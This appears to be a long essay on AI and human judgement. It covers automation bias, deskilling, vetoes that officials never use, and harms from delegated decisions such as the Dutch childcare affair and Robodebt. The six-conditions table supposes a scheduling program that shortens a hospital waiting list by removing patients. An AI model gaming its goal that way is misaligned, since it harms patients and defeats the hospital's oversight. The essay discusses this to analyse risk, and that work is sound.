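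Irrelevant emotional details can also sway a model's moral judgement. Zhu and Lazar cite a 2026 study by Shaw and colleagues in which such details shifted models' judgements by more than 30%, even in fairly clear cases. A man who describes his debt in a self-pitying tone might get different advice from one who states the same facts calmly. A good friend might make the same mistake, but part of discernment is noticing when this is happening.

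Three dilemmas are a small sample, and developers may well train away much of this instability. For now, models fall somewhere between the two advisers. They know a lot about what can matter morally and usually reach verdicts that people accept, but they don't reliably keep track of what matters when a dilemma is presented differently.

### The case for keeping some decisions human

Some writers argue that people should keep making certain decisions themselves even if a machine would make them well. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, came to this view because of ELIZA, a program he wrote in the mid-1960s. It imitated a psychotherapist, largely by turning the user's statements into questions. His secretary had watched him write it, yet she asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private. Some psychiatrists suggested that such programs could one day treat patients.

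Weizenbaum was appalled, and in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) he gave two arguments against handing such work to machines. The first was that nobody knew how to make a computer wise, so nobody should give computers tasks that demand wisdom. This argument would no longer hold if machines became wise. The second was that it is wrong to substitute a computer for a person in any role that involves "interpersonal respect, understanding, and love," however capable the computer is. John McCarthy, a founder of AI research, had asked what judges know that nobody could tell a computer, and had answered that there was nothing. Weizenbaum thought even asking this was obscene, because it assumed that a judge's knowledge was all that mattered.

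The philosopher Scott Robbins distinguishes descriptive decisions from evaluative ones. A program makes a descriptive decision when it reports that a scan shows a fracture or that an applicant has worked as a nurse for five years, and someone can check whether it is right. It makes an evaluative decision when it labels an applicant a good candidate. Robbins opposes letting machines make evaluative decisions because nobody can verify them in the same way and people would lose control over the standards they use to judge one another.

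Distinguishing predictions from value judgments is useful, but many decisions involve both. A 30% chance that a defendant will commit a crime if released is a prediction, and researchers can check such predictions against what defendants later do. Calling him "high risk" adds the judgment that 30% is too high. A court can let a program make the prediction and still set the threshold itself, but only if someone recognizes that these are separate decisions.

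The Vatican set out its view of moral decisions in *Antiqua et Nova*, a doctrinal note from January 2025. According to the note, only a human being is truly a moral agent, because only a human being decides freely and accepts the consequences. Pope Leo XIV's encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas* (2026) is about safeguarding the human person in the time of AI. He signed it on 15 May, exactly 135 years after Leo XIII issued *Rerum Novarum*, the Church's response to the treatment of workers in the industrial age. By choosing that date, Leo XIV put AI on a level with industrialisation as a threat to human dignity.

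Halla Tómasdóttir, the president of Iceland, reached a similar position without appealing to theology. In *Human Judgement Is the Most Powerful Technology in the AI Age*, Tómasdóttir (2026) writes that "we must not surrender human judgment, accountability, or conscience to machines." The legal scholars Solove and Matsumi (2024) argue a little more cautiously that decisions about people involve emotional and moral considerations that algorithms are not ready to handle and may never be.

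These writers differ in emphasis, but together they suggest the following argument:

1. Whoever makes a serious decision about a person must be answerable for it, must be able to care about that person, and must owe them a reason.
2. A machine cannot be answerable, cannot care, and cannot owe anybody anything.
3. So a machine should not make serious decisions about people, even if it would make them well.

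Most people would accept the second premise for today's machines. The first is harder to assess because it combines three requirements that may not apply to every decision.

### A judge, a nurse and a parent

Prison sentencing is the strongest example for the argument. Human Rights Watch (2018) concedes that a well-trained algorithm might sentence more rationally than a judge who is hungry, angry or prejudiced. It still holds that relieving judges of responsibility for taking away a person's liberty offends human dignity, and that truly hearing the accused is essential to a fair judgement.

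The requirement to give a reason does not by itself rule out a machine. A language model can write a justification for a criminal sentence, and an appeal court could review it. Machidon and colleagues' warning about stated reasons would apply, but it also applies to judges. The bail judges who paid too much attention to the current charge probably didn't say so in court.

Accountability is a more serious obstacle. A judge who gives a reason for a sentence commits herself to that reason. Lawyers can hold her to it in the next similar case, and she can be ashamed if she was wrong. If a machine passed the sentence, the officials who bought the machine could answer for its decision, as a hospital answers for its equipment. But they would be defending a policy that covered thousands of defendants, and each defendant wants somebody to answer for his own sentence. A sentence also expresses the community's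 blame, and it is doubtful that a machine can blame anyone.

The argument is much weaker for a triage nurse, who decides the order in which patients in an emergency department see a doctor. A man with chest pain wants the nurse to be right about how urgent his condition is, and if a program were better at this, fewer people would die in the waiting room. The hospital owes the other patients a reason for the order, but it only has to tell them that his condition is more urgent. It can also take responsibility for the program's mistakes. Patients do need someone to care about them while they wait, but that person doesn't have to set the order. A nurse who no longer had to rank patients might have more time for them.

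After a disaster, when there aren't enough doctors to save everyone, triage becomes more like sentencing. Somebody has to decide whether to treat the people who are worst off or those most likely to survive. A program can estimate the chances of survival, but choosing between the two rules is evaluative in Robbins's sense, and the families of those who die are entitled to an explanation from the people who chose.

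Suppose parents must decide whether their ten-year-old, who is being bullied, should change schools. They rarely have to justify such a decision to anyone, and they may reasonably keep some of their reasons from the child. But caring matters more here than in the other two cases. The child needs a good school, and he also needs to know that the people who love him thought hard about the decision and will be there if it goes badly. A machine could give excellent advice about the schools, but if the parents simply followed it, the child might end up in a better school and lose some of that assurance.

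Even parents' authority has limits. Their love and responsibility entitle them to make ordinary mistakes, but not to refuse a blood transfusion that would save their child's life. Courts in many countries overrule parents who refuse one.

The first premise is therefore too broad. Sentencing requires someone who can be held responsible for the decision, and a parent's choice requires someone who cares. Ordinary triage mostly requires accuracy, as long as someone is responsible for the system as a whole.

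### When the human decision is worse

The main reply to the argument is that a worse human decision also wrongs the person judged. Kleinberg's simulations suggested that an algorithm could jail far fewer defendants with no increase in crime. If that were even partly right, many defendants would be losing their jobs and homes because a judge rather than an algorithm had decided their cases, and having faced the judge in person would be little comfort to them.

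Someone who wants to keep the decision human can answer that being judged by something that can't answer for its judgment is a wrong, to be weighed against the wrong of a bad outcome. That is fair, but they must weigh both honestly. Keeping a decision human can lead to worse outcomes, usually for people other than the person arguing for it.

The reply is strongest when the machine is much more accurate and outcomes can show this. That holds for some predictions about bail and may become true of triage. The reply is much weaker for sentencing, where nobody can establish that the machine's sentences are better. A machine might be more consistent than judges, and consistency is part of justice, but its sentences could also be consistently too harsh.

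Answerability can also count in favour of using machines, because a judge who must answer for her decisions should be able to explain why she ignored a prediction that is usually more accurate than her own. The obvious compromise is for the machine to predict and the judge to decide, and some laws already require a person to make the final decision. Solove and Matsumi warn that combining human and machine decision-making is harder than it may seem. If the judge merely signs whatever the machine recommends, she is responsible for the decision even though she hasn't listened to the defendant.

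## What happens to human judgement when machines advise

When a machine predicts and a person decides, she can accept or override the prediction. Her overrides improve the results only if she picks the right cases. Relying on the machine may also change how well she judges without it.

### When an override helps

Suppose that a machine is right in a share m of all cases and a person overrides it in a share v. In the overridden cases, the machine is right a share q of the time and the person a share p. The pair starts with the machine's accuracy, loses the correct answers that the person discards, and gains the correct answers that she puts in:

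joint accuracy = m − vq + vp = m + v(p − q)

Overriding the machine therefore helps only if p is greater than q, whatever the person's overall accuracy. Someone who is usually worse than the machine can still improve its results by choosing well which cases to override, and an excellent judge can make them worse by choosing badly.

The table applies this to 1,000 yes-or-no cases in which a person overrides 100 of the machine's answers.

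| Machine alone | Machine's mistakes among the 100 overrides | Person and machine together |
|---|---|---|
| 900 right | 60 | 900 + 60 − 40 = 920 right |
| 900 right | 10, the expected number if she overrides at random | 900 + 10 − 90 = 820 right |
| 980 right | 20, which is every mistake it makes | 980 + 20 − 80 = 920 right |

Because these are yes-or-no cases, her overrides help only if the machine was wrong in more than half of the cases she overrides. The machine in the first two rows is wrong in a tenth of all cases, so she has to find a group of cases in which it is wrong more than five times as often as usual. People with a broken leg, as in Meehl's example, would be such a group.

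In the last row, she catches every mistake but still makes the results worse, because she also rejects 80 correct answers. As a machine improves, people need to override it less often, but they may not notice the improvement.

A diagnosis has many possible answers, so the doctor and the machine can both be wrong. If a doctor overrides 100 of the machine's diagnoses, and the machine was right in 20 of those cases while she was right in 30, her overrides help overall, even though 70 of the patients still get a wrong diagnosis.

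### People and machines working together

Researchers have run hundreds of experiments on how well people work with AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI, which produces text, images or other content. They measured each difference with Hedges' g, which is the gap between two groups' average results divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how widely individual results vary), with a small correction for small samples. On a test with a standard deviation of 10 points, a g of 0.5 means a gap of 5 points.

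People working with AI did better than people working alone (g = 0.53). But only 171 of the results came from experiments that also tested the AI alone. In those, people with AI did worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.35). A hospital that only compared doctors with and without AI could conclude that the combination was a success and miss that the AI would have done better alone.

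The second comparison is slightly unfair to the teams, because the better of two measured averages is usually partly due to luck. This probably explains only a small part of the gap.

The same researchers found a similar pattern in 2024, in experiments that mostly used older kinds of AI. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, point out that in those experiments people and the machine together beat either alone when people were better than the machine (g = 0.46), but did worse than the machine alone when the machine was better (g = −0.54). This fits the override formula, since people who know more than the machine can more easily tell when it is wrong.

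*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes a trial in which 50 doctors worked on difficult written cases. Those who could consult GPT-4, a language model from 2023, scored 76%, and those without it scored 74%. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The trial didn't measure why the doctors gained so little. They may have asked poor questions, or rejected correct suggestions that contradicted their first impressions.

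Sánchez suggests that the effort needed to check a machine's advice matters. A radiologist can check a spot that software marks on a scan by looking at it, but checking a diagnosis that a model proposes in fluent prose takes much the same reasoning as reaching one from scratch.

### Dividing the work

Vaccaro and colleagues found that combining people and AI worked better when they handled different parts of a task. The combination improved more on people working alone, and it also did better relative to whichever of the two was stronger alone. This makes sense, because a person who does her own part doesn't have to guess when to overrule the machine on its part.

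A large Swedish trial of breast cancer screening shows how software can help radiologists. Two radiologists normally read every mammogram. In the trial's AI group, software scored each mammogram for risk and marked suspicious areas, and only one radiologist read most of the low-risk mammograms. Sánchez reports that among nearly 106,000 women, screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard screening, and cut radiologists' reading work by 44%. Cancers that surfaced between screenings were no more common with AI, so the lighter workload apparently didn't cause radiologists to miss more cancers. The trial didn't test the software alone, so it can't show that radiologists using the software did better than the software would have done by itself.

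The evidence from the pooled experiments is weaker. Experiments that divided the work may also have differed from the rest in other ways, and Vaccaro and colleagues tested many such factors without correcting for the number of tests. They therefore treat this result as an idea for new experiments. Results also varied widely between experiments, and smaller experiments tended to report larger benefits from AI, which can be a sign that disappointing results went unpublished.

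AI agents searched for the papers, read them and extracted the numbers. The researchers checked samples of only 30 papers at each stage. A model from a different company checked further samples, agreed with 83% of the decisions about which papers to include, and found no errors in the extracted numbers. The extraction is probably accurate enough for averages this large, but readers can't infer much about any particular job from the averages. The experiments also can't show how years of working with AI affect people's skills.

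### Following bad advice

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when available evidence shows it to be wrong, which leaves the machine's errors uncorrected. The best-known medical demonstration is a 2023 experiment by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists graded how suspicious 50 mammograms looked. The radiologists believed that a new AI system was suggesting a grade for each one, but the researchers had chosen the suggestions. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

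| Radiologists' experience | Correct grades when the suggestion was right | Correct grades when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| A great deal | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These rates imply that the least experienced group graded about 25 of the 40 mammograms correctly, fewer than the 28 they would have got right by copying every suggestion. They followed most of the bad advice and rejected some of the good advice. The most experienced group got about 28 or 29 right, so even they did little or no better than the system, which was wrong 30% of the time.

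Real screening software makes far fewer mistakes than this, and the radiologists knew that no patient would suffer. Every reading came with a suggestion, so the experiment doesn't show how well they would have done without one.

In a smaller study that did include that comparison, ten British screening specialists read 60 cases with and without AI prompts. Sánchez reports that for cancers the AI had failed to mark, their median detection rate was 71% without AI and 39% with it. They seem to have treated a missing mark as a sign that the scan was clear, although nobody had told them so. Radiologists are less likely to question a missing mark than a wrong one because only the wrong mark gives them something to examine.

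Automation bias also occurs outside medicine. Margondai and colleagues describe an experiment in which management consultants using AI worked faster and completed more tasks, but were 19 percentage points less likely to be correct on a task just beyond the AI's ability. In another, recruiters given a very good AI system read applications less carefully and performed worse than recruiters given one deliberately made less accurate. Paying less attention to a reliable system is reasonable up to a point, but it makes the system's rare mistakes harder to catch.

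When researchers gave doctors the same wrong advice and attributed it either to an AI system or to a human expert, their accuracy fell by a similar amount in both cases. The term "automation bias" may therefore make the problem sound more specific to machines than it is.

Newer trials have used language models. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* tested 44 doctors who had completed 20 hours of training in using AI. Half could consult suggestions with serious errors planted in three of six cases, and they reasoned less accurately than the other half, whose suggestions had no planted errors. The training didn't eliminate this effect, and without an untrained group, the trial couldn't show whether training reduced it.

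Experience in the subject itself may protect people more. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026) tested 20 trainee radiologists, who assessed written breast cancer cases with AI risk estimates, some of which contradicted the cases. The more advanced trainees had about a tenth the odds of automation bias. The sample is far too small for the exact figure to be reliable, but the direction of the effect agrees with the mammography experiment.

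Developers often propose having the machine explain its advice. In Vaccaro and colleagues' data, people gained more from AI that gave explanations. Sánchez warns that a persuasive explanation can also make people trust wrong advice. Both could be true, because explanations could help on average but do harm when the machine is wrong.

A simpler precaution is for the doctor to write down her own opinion before she sees the machine's. She can then compare the two, though this takes time and she might still abandon a correct opinion too easily.

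### Losing skills through disuse

In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the "ironies of automation". Designers automate the easy parts of a job and leave people the hard parts, but people then lose the practice that prepared them for the hard ones. The resulting loss of skill is called deskilling. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) brought it to wide attention in medical AI.

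In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Four Polish clinics introduced AI software that marks possible growths on the screen, and from then on they switched it on or off depending on the date of the examination. The researchers compared examinations without AI in the three months before the introduction and the three months after. They left out the first 100 examinations at each clinic after the introduction, so that the doctors could get used to the software.

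The 19 doctors had an average of almost 28 years' experience. Before their clinics introduced AI, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. Afterwards, on days without AI, they found one in 22.4% of 648 patients. This drop of 6 percentage points matters because missed adenomas can become cancers, and chance alone would rarely produce a drop this large. But the study had no comparison group of clinics that never used AI, so some other change over the same months may have caused it.

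Patients in the second period were slightly younger, which would lower the number of adenomas, but more of them were men, which would raise it. The decline remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex, but they couldn't adjust for everything. Poland suspended its national screening programme on January 1, 2022, in the middle of the second period. This freed the clinics to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the total number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas to find, or the doctors may have been busier. The researchers had no record of how long the doctors spent looking.

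The detection rate also fell most at the clinic that started with the highest rate, as it would if that clinic's starting rate had been high by chance. Even with the software on, the doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, a smaller share than before they had the software. Deskilling could explain this if the software made up for only part of the lost skill. But a change in the patients would also explain it, by lowering detection with and without AI.

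The number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed, which Margondai and colleagues consider hard to reconcile with real deskilling. But this is weaker evidence against deskilling than it seems, because advanced adenomas are mostly large and a less attentive doctor would probably miss small ones first. The study also included only about 90 advanced adenomas.

According to Science Media Centre's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), outside experts cautioned against blaming AI alone. In letters to the journal, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argued that doctors may be shifting their attention to other parts of the examination, and that this is harmless if they can still manage without the software. They recommended regular practice with it switched off. Budzyń and colleagues replied that they had meant their study to generate hypotheses, not to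 settle the matter.

### Later colonoscopy studies

A Norwegian trial has since tested what happens after doctors stop using the software. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI. Yuichi Mori also worked on the Polish study. The table shows how often the doctors found a polyp (a growth of any type) at least 5 millimetres across.

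| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors found more polyps with the software. After allowing for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found no clear gain or loss in either group once the software was removed. However, the trial can't rule out a fall among the experienced doctors from 28% to about 23%, which would be almost as large as the Polish fall. It also didn't count the smallest polyps, which a less attentive doctor is most likely to miss. Since the software hadn't helped the experienced doctors, they may never have come to depend on it.

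The Polish doctors switched between days with and without AI, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect might be temporary. This seems plausible because doctors with decades of experience are unlikely to forget what an adenoma looks like within three months. They may have got used to waiting for the software to mark one, and looked around less when it was off.

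*Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026) describes a Japanese study of 53 doctors over three years. Doctors who were already good at finding adenomas kept improving in examinations done without AI, while weaker ones showed no clear change. This is evidence against severe deskilling, though doctors gaining experience might have improved even more without the software.

Based on these studies, a short-term loss of attention seems more likely than a lasting loss of skill, but neither is certain. Evidence from other fields is mixed. Margondai and colleagues report that pilots who rely on automation mostly keep their ability to handle the controls, but get worse at keeping track of the situation and working out what has gone wrong. Calculators in schools generally improved students' problem-solving.

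Some skills are not worth keeping. Few people need to do long division by hand, because a calculator is nearly always available and almost never wrong. A skill is worth maintaining if people will need it when the machine fails, or if they use it to notice the failure.

### Learning with AI

Beginners may never acquire a skill if AI does the exercises for them. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), Hamsa Bastani and colleagues tested this with nearly a thousand high school students in Turkey. Some students practised mathematics with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot, some with a version that gave teacher-designed hints and avoided giving away the answer, and some with only their books and notes.

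The ordinary chatbot raised students' practice scores by 48%, but when they then took an exam without it, they scored 17% lower than students who had practised without AI. Many of them had just asked the chatbot for the answers. The hint-giving version raised practice scores by 127%, and its users did about as well on the exam as the students without AI. Practice scores were therefore a poor guide to how much students had learned.

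A Stanford review in November 2026 found that only 52 of the 1,686 papers it covered could test cause and effect, according to Education Week's *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning? The Answer Isn't So Simple*. Students generally learned more when AI gave explanations or practice than when it did the work for them, but neither use helped consistently. This fits the Turkish experiment, in which even the better chatbot didn't improve exam results.

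Adults at work may learn more, because they can see how an answer turns out. In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied customer-support agents whose software suggested replies. The software made the less experienced agents about 30% more productive. During outages, agents still worked faster than they had before they got the software. They had apparently learned from its suggestions, which it based partly on what the best agents wrote.

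### Where the next experts will come from

Trainee radiologists learn by reading ordinary scans, junior lawyers by checking contracts, and new programmers by fixing small bugs. Employers pay for this work because they need it done, and the juniors gain experience by doing it. Many people worry that if AI takes over this work, nobody will get the practice that produces experts, even though employers will still need experts to check the machines. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* calls it "never-skilling" when people fail to develop a skill for this reason.

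The argument assumes that AI is taking juniors' work, but the evidence for this is still mixed. Margondai and colleagues cite payroll data on 25,000 Danish workers, which showed no clear effect of chatbots on pay or hours after two years. Employment of junior software developers in the United States has fallen behind that of senior ones, but high interest rates and earlier overhiring may partly explain this. These findings mostly predate AI agents that can handle long tasks alone, so they are weak evidence about what will happen next.

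Ordinary junior work is often a rather bad way to learn, yet the argument also assumes it is the only good one. Trainee doctors see whichever patients arrive, may wait years to see a rare disease, and often never find out whether they were right. An AI tutor could give them hundreds of past cases with known outcomes, concentrate on the kinds they get wrong, and correct them immediately. Kahneman and Klein's conditions for skilled intuition are reliable cues and prompt feedback, and this training could meet them better than many jobs do. Chess players already improve by studying with programs far stronger than any teacher.

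*Artificial intelligence-based expert trajectory guidance* provides some evidence from surgery that people can learn movements from AI guidance rather than just follow it. Trainees used a surgical robot to practise stitching wounds in kidneys outside the body, and AI showed some of them the path an expert's instruments would follow. These trainees did better than the others even in three sessions without the guidance, and they beat them on six key measures at the final assessment.

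But stitching a kidney has a measurable result. An AI tutor can't give reliable feedback on whether a judge's sentence was just, and it can't easily reproduce cues that nobody records. A trainee doctor who practises on written cases won't learn to notice that a child in the waiting room isn't laughing. To learn skills like this, trainees still need to see real patients alongside someone who already knows what to look for.

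Training experts will also be harder to fund if AI does the useful work that juniors once did, because that work paid for much of their training. Each employer will be tempted to save money by hiring experts trained elsewhere, and if they all do this, experts will eventually run short. Airlines pay for pilots to practise emergencies in simulators largely because regulators require it. Other professions may need a similar rule, and they would have to introduce it well before the shortage appears, because training a new radiologist, for example, takes more than a decade.

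## When delegating a decision to AI becomes dangerous

The doctors in these experiments could always reject the machine's advice, but an organisation can let a machine's decisions take effect before anyone reviews them. The danger depends on the machine's accuracy, but also on what it decides, who checks it and what happens after a mistake.

### Advice, veto and full delegation

Suppose a city council uses a program to assess claims for housing benefit. If the program only gives advice, nothing happens to a claim until an official acts. If the official has a veto, the program's decision takes effect unless she stops it within, say, a day. Under full delegation, the decision takes effect immediately, without review. When the official is ill, claims pile up under the advisory arrangement, and the council soon notices. Under the veto arrangement, decisions go out as usual without anyone checking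 them.

If the official never uses her veto, the decisions are the same as under full delegation. In the formula for joint accuracy, m + v(p − q), the share of overrides v is then zero, so joint accuracy equals the machine's accuracy m, however good her own judgement is. The same is true if the machine only advises her and she always follows its advice.

A council official who can veto an AI program's decisions may not have time to do so. If the program decides 10,000 claims a day and she works eight hours, she has just under three seconds for each. If a proper check takes three minutes, the council would need 63 officials to check every claim.

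An unused veto could also mean that the program has made no mistakes worth stopping. The council could test this by mixing 50 wrong decisions in with the real ones and cancelling any that the official misses. If she stops only two, the council has in practice fully delegated these decisions to the program, even though she formally has a veto.

*When Should Machines Make Decisions?* (Conn, 2017) presents several researchers' views on the principle that people should choose whether and how to delegate decisions to AI. The psychologist Joshua Greene takes it to mean that machines may make decisions as long as people have decided which ones. If people get into the habit of not using their veto, the machine ends up making decisions that nobody chose to delegate. John Havens, who worked on ethical standards for engineers, thinks the most dangerous time is when people hear that a system works 99%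 of the time and that they can just sit there, because they stop paying attention and then struggle to step in when something goes wrong.

### Six conditions

Full delegation is often harmless, as when an automatic car changes gears without the driver's approval. Six conditions make it more dangerous. Each row of this table compares two cases that differ in only one of these conditions.

| Condition | Safer case | More dangerous case |
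|---|---|---|
| The goal set differs from the goal meant | A hospital that wants to treat patients sooner rewards its scheduling program for shorter waits until treatment | It rewards the program for a shorter waiting list, which the program can also achieve by removing patients |
| Nobody notices errors in time | A council phones a random sample of refused families every week | It looks at its refusals once a year |
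| Nobody can undo the result | A program moves old medical records to an archive | It deletes them |
| The same error repeats across many cases | One landlord in a city uses a faulty program to screen tenants | Every landlord in the city uses it |
| The person affected can't contest the decision, and nobody answers for it | A refused applicant gets the reasons and can appeal to an official who is responsible for the result | She gets a form letter, and the staff tell her that the computer decided |
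| Nobody is left who could take over | Staff at a port still plan the loading of one ship a week without the software | The last person who could do this has retired |

The machine can do more harm in the second case of each pair, though it is no less capable. A tenant whom one landlord wrongly refuses can look elsewhere, but if every landlord in the city uses the same program, she may have to leave.

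No condition makes delegation dangerous by itself. A decision that can't be undone is dangerous only if the stakes are also high. Hardly anyone minds, for example, when a spam filter permanently deletes adverts. The conditions also make one another worse, because an error that nobody notices has more time to repeat, and people who can't contest a decision can't alert anyone to the error.

### A goal with something missing

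On 6 May 2010, an American investment firm wanted to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, whose value followed the S&P 500 share index. US regulators later reported that its selling program was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. The firm presumably also wanted a decent price, but the rule left this out. High-speed trading programs at other firms bought the contracts and sold them on to one another within seconds. This raised the volume, so the selling program sold faster while the price was falling.

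At the lowest point of what is now called the flash crash, the Dow Jones index of leading American shares was down almost 1,000 points on the day, or about 9%, and most of the fall took only minutes. The selling program followed a fixed rule and used no learned model. It was probably not the only cause, since prosecutors later charged a British trader, Navinder Sarao, who had been placing large orders that he meant to cancel.

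The damage was limited because the error was obvious and partly reversible. An automatic safeguard stopped trading in the futures for five seconds, and prices began to recover soon after trading resumed. Exchanges later cancelled thousands of trades made at absurd prices, including some in which shares sold for a cent.

Someone could at least spot the gap in a rule about volume by reading it. Greene points out that instructions to a more flexible machine rest on many unstated assumptions. An employee whose boss tells him to "go figure it out" knows not to break the law or spend all the company's money on one small problem. AI agents often get equally loose instructions.

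### When fewer errors do more harm

Suppose the council's program makes 10,000 decisions a day and gets 3% of them wrong, and nobody notices for 60 days. In that time it makes 600,000 decisions, 18,000 of them wrong. Officials with a 5% error rate would make 30,000 errors on the same cases, so the program looks clearly better.

Suppose these decisions cover 300,000 families, with one decision per family each month, and every error costs a family that month's payment. If the officials' errors fall at random, about 750 families (0.05 × 0.05 × 300,000) miss their payments two months in a row. But the program's errors might all come from one fault, such as misreading foreign payslips, and then the same 9,000 families would miss both payments.

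| | Errors | Families missing one payment | Families missing both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officials, errors at random | 30,000 | 28,500 | 750 |
| Program, errors at random | 18,000 | 17,460 | 270 |
| Program, errors on one group | 18,000 | 0 | 9,000 |

With the fault, the program makes 40% fewer errors than the officials, but twelve times as many families miss both payments. A family might get through one missed payment on its savings but lose its home after a second. On these figures, the program does more harm overall than the officials if missing both payments is more than about 3.5 times as bad as missing one.

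The program does less harm than the officials if the errors are minor, such as when the council makes up each missing payment within a few days, because it inconveniences 9,000 families instead of 29,250. The program may also be better if the officials' errors are not random, because a prejudiced official can treat the same families badly every month. A single fault is also easy to correct once someone finds it. If somebody had noticed after ten days, the program would have made only 3,000 errors, and no family would have missed two payments.

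Some people would still object that 9,000 families carry all the risk so that everybody else can have none. This objection is strongest when the families share something like nationality, because the program then discriminates against them, and a lower total doesn't excuse that.

Finding the fault helps only if the council can do without the program while repairing it. If the council has dismissed the 63 officials who could check the claims, it has to choose between decisions it knows are often wrong for some families and no decisions at all. It could be in nearly the same position if the officials still worked there but had lost the skill to check claims.

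### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Dutch tax authority used a machine-learning model to score childcare benefit applications by their risk of inaccuracy, according to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021). Officials then examined the applications with the highest scores. DutchNews.nl (2021) reported that Amnesty's researchers found the model considered whether applicants were Dutch citizens and gave higher scores to those who weren't.

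A parent who reads little Dutch is probably more likely to make mistakes on a form, but a mistake is not fraud. According to an article in the AI Incident Database, the authorities penalised families on suspicion of fraud alone. Demands for repayment pushed tens of thousands of families into poverty, and more than a thousand children went into foster care. The Dutch government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

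The model caused only part of this. It was used to select people for investigation, but officials decided what happened to them. For years they demanded a whole year's benefit back over small mistakes, and the highest administrative court allowed it. Officials also stopped payments to hundreds of families only because they used a childminding agency under suspicion. However, the model's scores came without reasons, which made it harder for officials to recognise a bad score and for parents to challenge it.

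The Netherlands is still trying to repair the damage, and the budget for this is heading towards €12 billion, according to NPO Radio 1's *Staatssecretaris toeslagenaffaire Palmen wil zichzelf overbodig maken*. Money can't give children back the years they spent away from their parents. In *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*, Van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti (2026) questioned the government about a 25 November court ruling that the state is liable for harm to one affected parent's children.

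The number of victims is uncertain. The newspaper NRC reported that the finance ministry had wrongly recognised at least 20,000 parents as victims, according to Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026). Officials had warned of this internally, but their superiors ignored them, and genuine victims waited longer for help.

### Robodebt

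Australia's Robodebt scheme did similar damage without machine learning. From 2016, the government took people's annual income from tax records, divided it evenly over 26 fortnights, and compared the result with what they had reported while on benefits. Suppose a student earned A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job, claimed benefits and truthfully reported no income. Her A$13,000 averaged out at A$500 a fortnight, so she seemed to have hidden that much each fortnight she was on benefits. She then had to prove that she owed nothing, perhaps with payslips from years before.

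The scheme sent about 20,000 letters a week, roughly as many as officials had previously sent in a year. It unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from more than 430,000 people before the government abandoned it in 2020. A royal commission later called it "crude and cruel".

Some people appealed and won. From 2017, members of the appeals tribunal ruled that averaging didn't prove a debt. The department neither challenged these rulings in court nor stopped averaging, so each successful appeal corrected one case and left the rule in place. When a machine applies one rule to everyone, people need a way to contest the rule as well as the decision in their own case.

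Lawyers could explain what was wrong with Robodebt because anyone can follow its arithmetic. Errors in a learned model are harder to explain, especially if the government keeps the model secret. JUSTICE's *Reforming Benefits Decision-Making* (2021) describes another Dutch welfare system whose risk models the government did not disclose even to the court examining the system.

### Petrov's decision

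On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system signalled that the United States had launched five nuclear missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, had to decide whether to tell his superiors that an attack was under way. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) describes a siren and a red screen flashing "launch", and the system showed its highest level of confidence. Petrov reported a false alarm. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) explains that he doubted the Americans would attack with only five missiles and knew that the system was new. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had triggered the alarm.

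This system had no learned model either, and it only gave advice. Soviet leaders would still have had to order a counterattack, but they would have had only minutes to decide, with an officer telling them the attack was real. If the alarm had launched missiles automatically, nobody could have asked why it showed only five incoming missiles. Petrov reasoned like the sociologist in Meehl's broken-leg example, since he knew something about how wars start that the satellites didn't measure.

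One good decision doesn't show that people are reliable. Petrov later said he had been far from certain, and he thought colleagues with purely military training might have reported an attack.

Human judgement has also brought war close. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, President Kennedy's military chiefs urged him to bomb and invade Cuba. They didn't know that Soviet troops there already had nuclear weapons to use against an invasion. On 27 October, while American ships were dropping small depth charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface, its captain reportedly ordered his crew to prepare a nuclear torpedo. By most accounts another officer, Vasili Arkhipov, talked him out of it.

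Kennedy, Arkhipov and Petrov were each able to prevent a disaster because they had a little time and enough authority to say no. AI could lengthen or shorten that time. Chatham House suggests that faster analysis of warning data might give leaders longer to decide, but that false alarms could make war more likely. *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* (Slovic and Lin, 2026) argues that current systems could speed up a crisis and overwhelm leaders with information, even if the systems had no authority to launch weapons.

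### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

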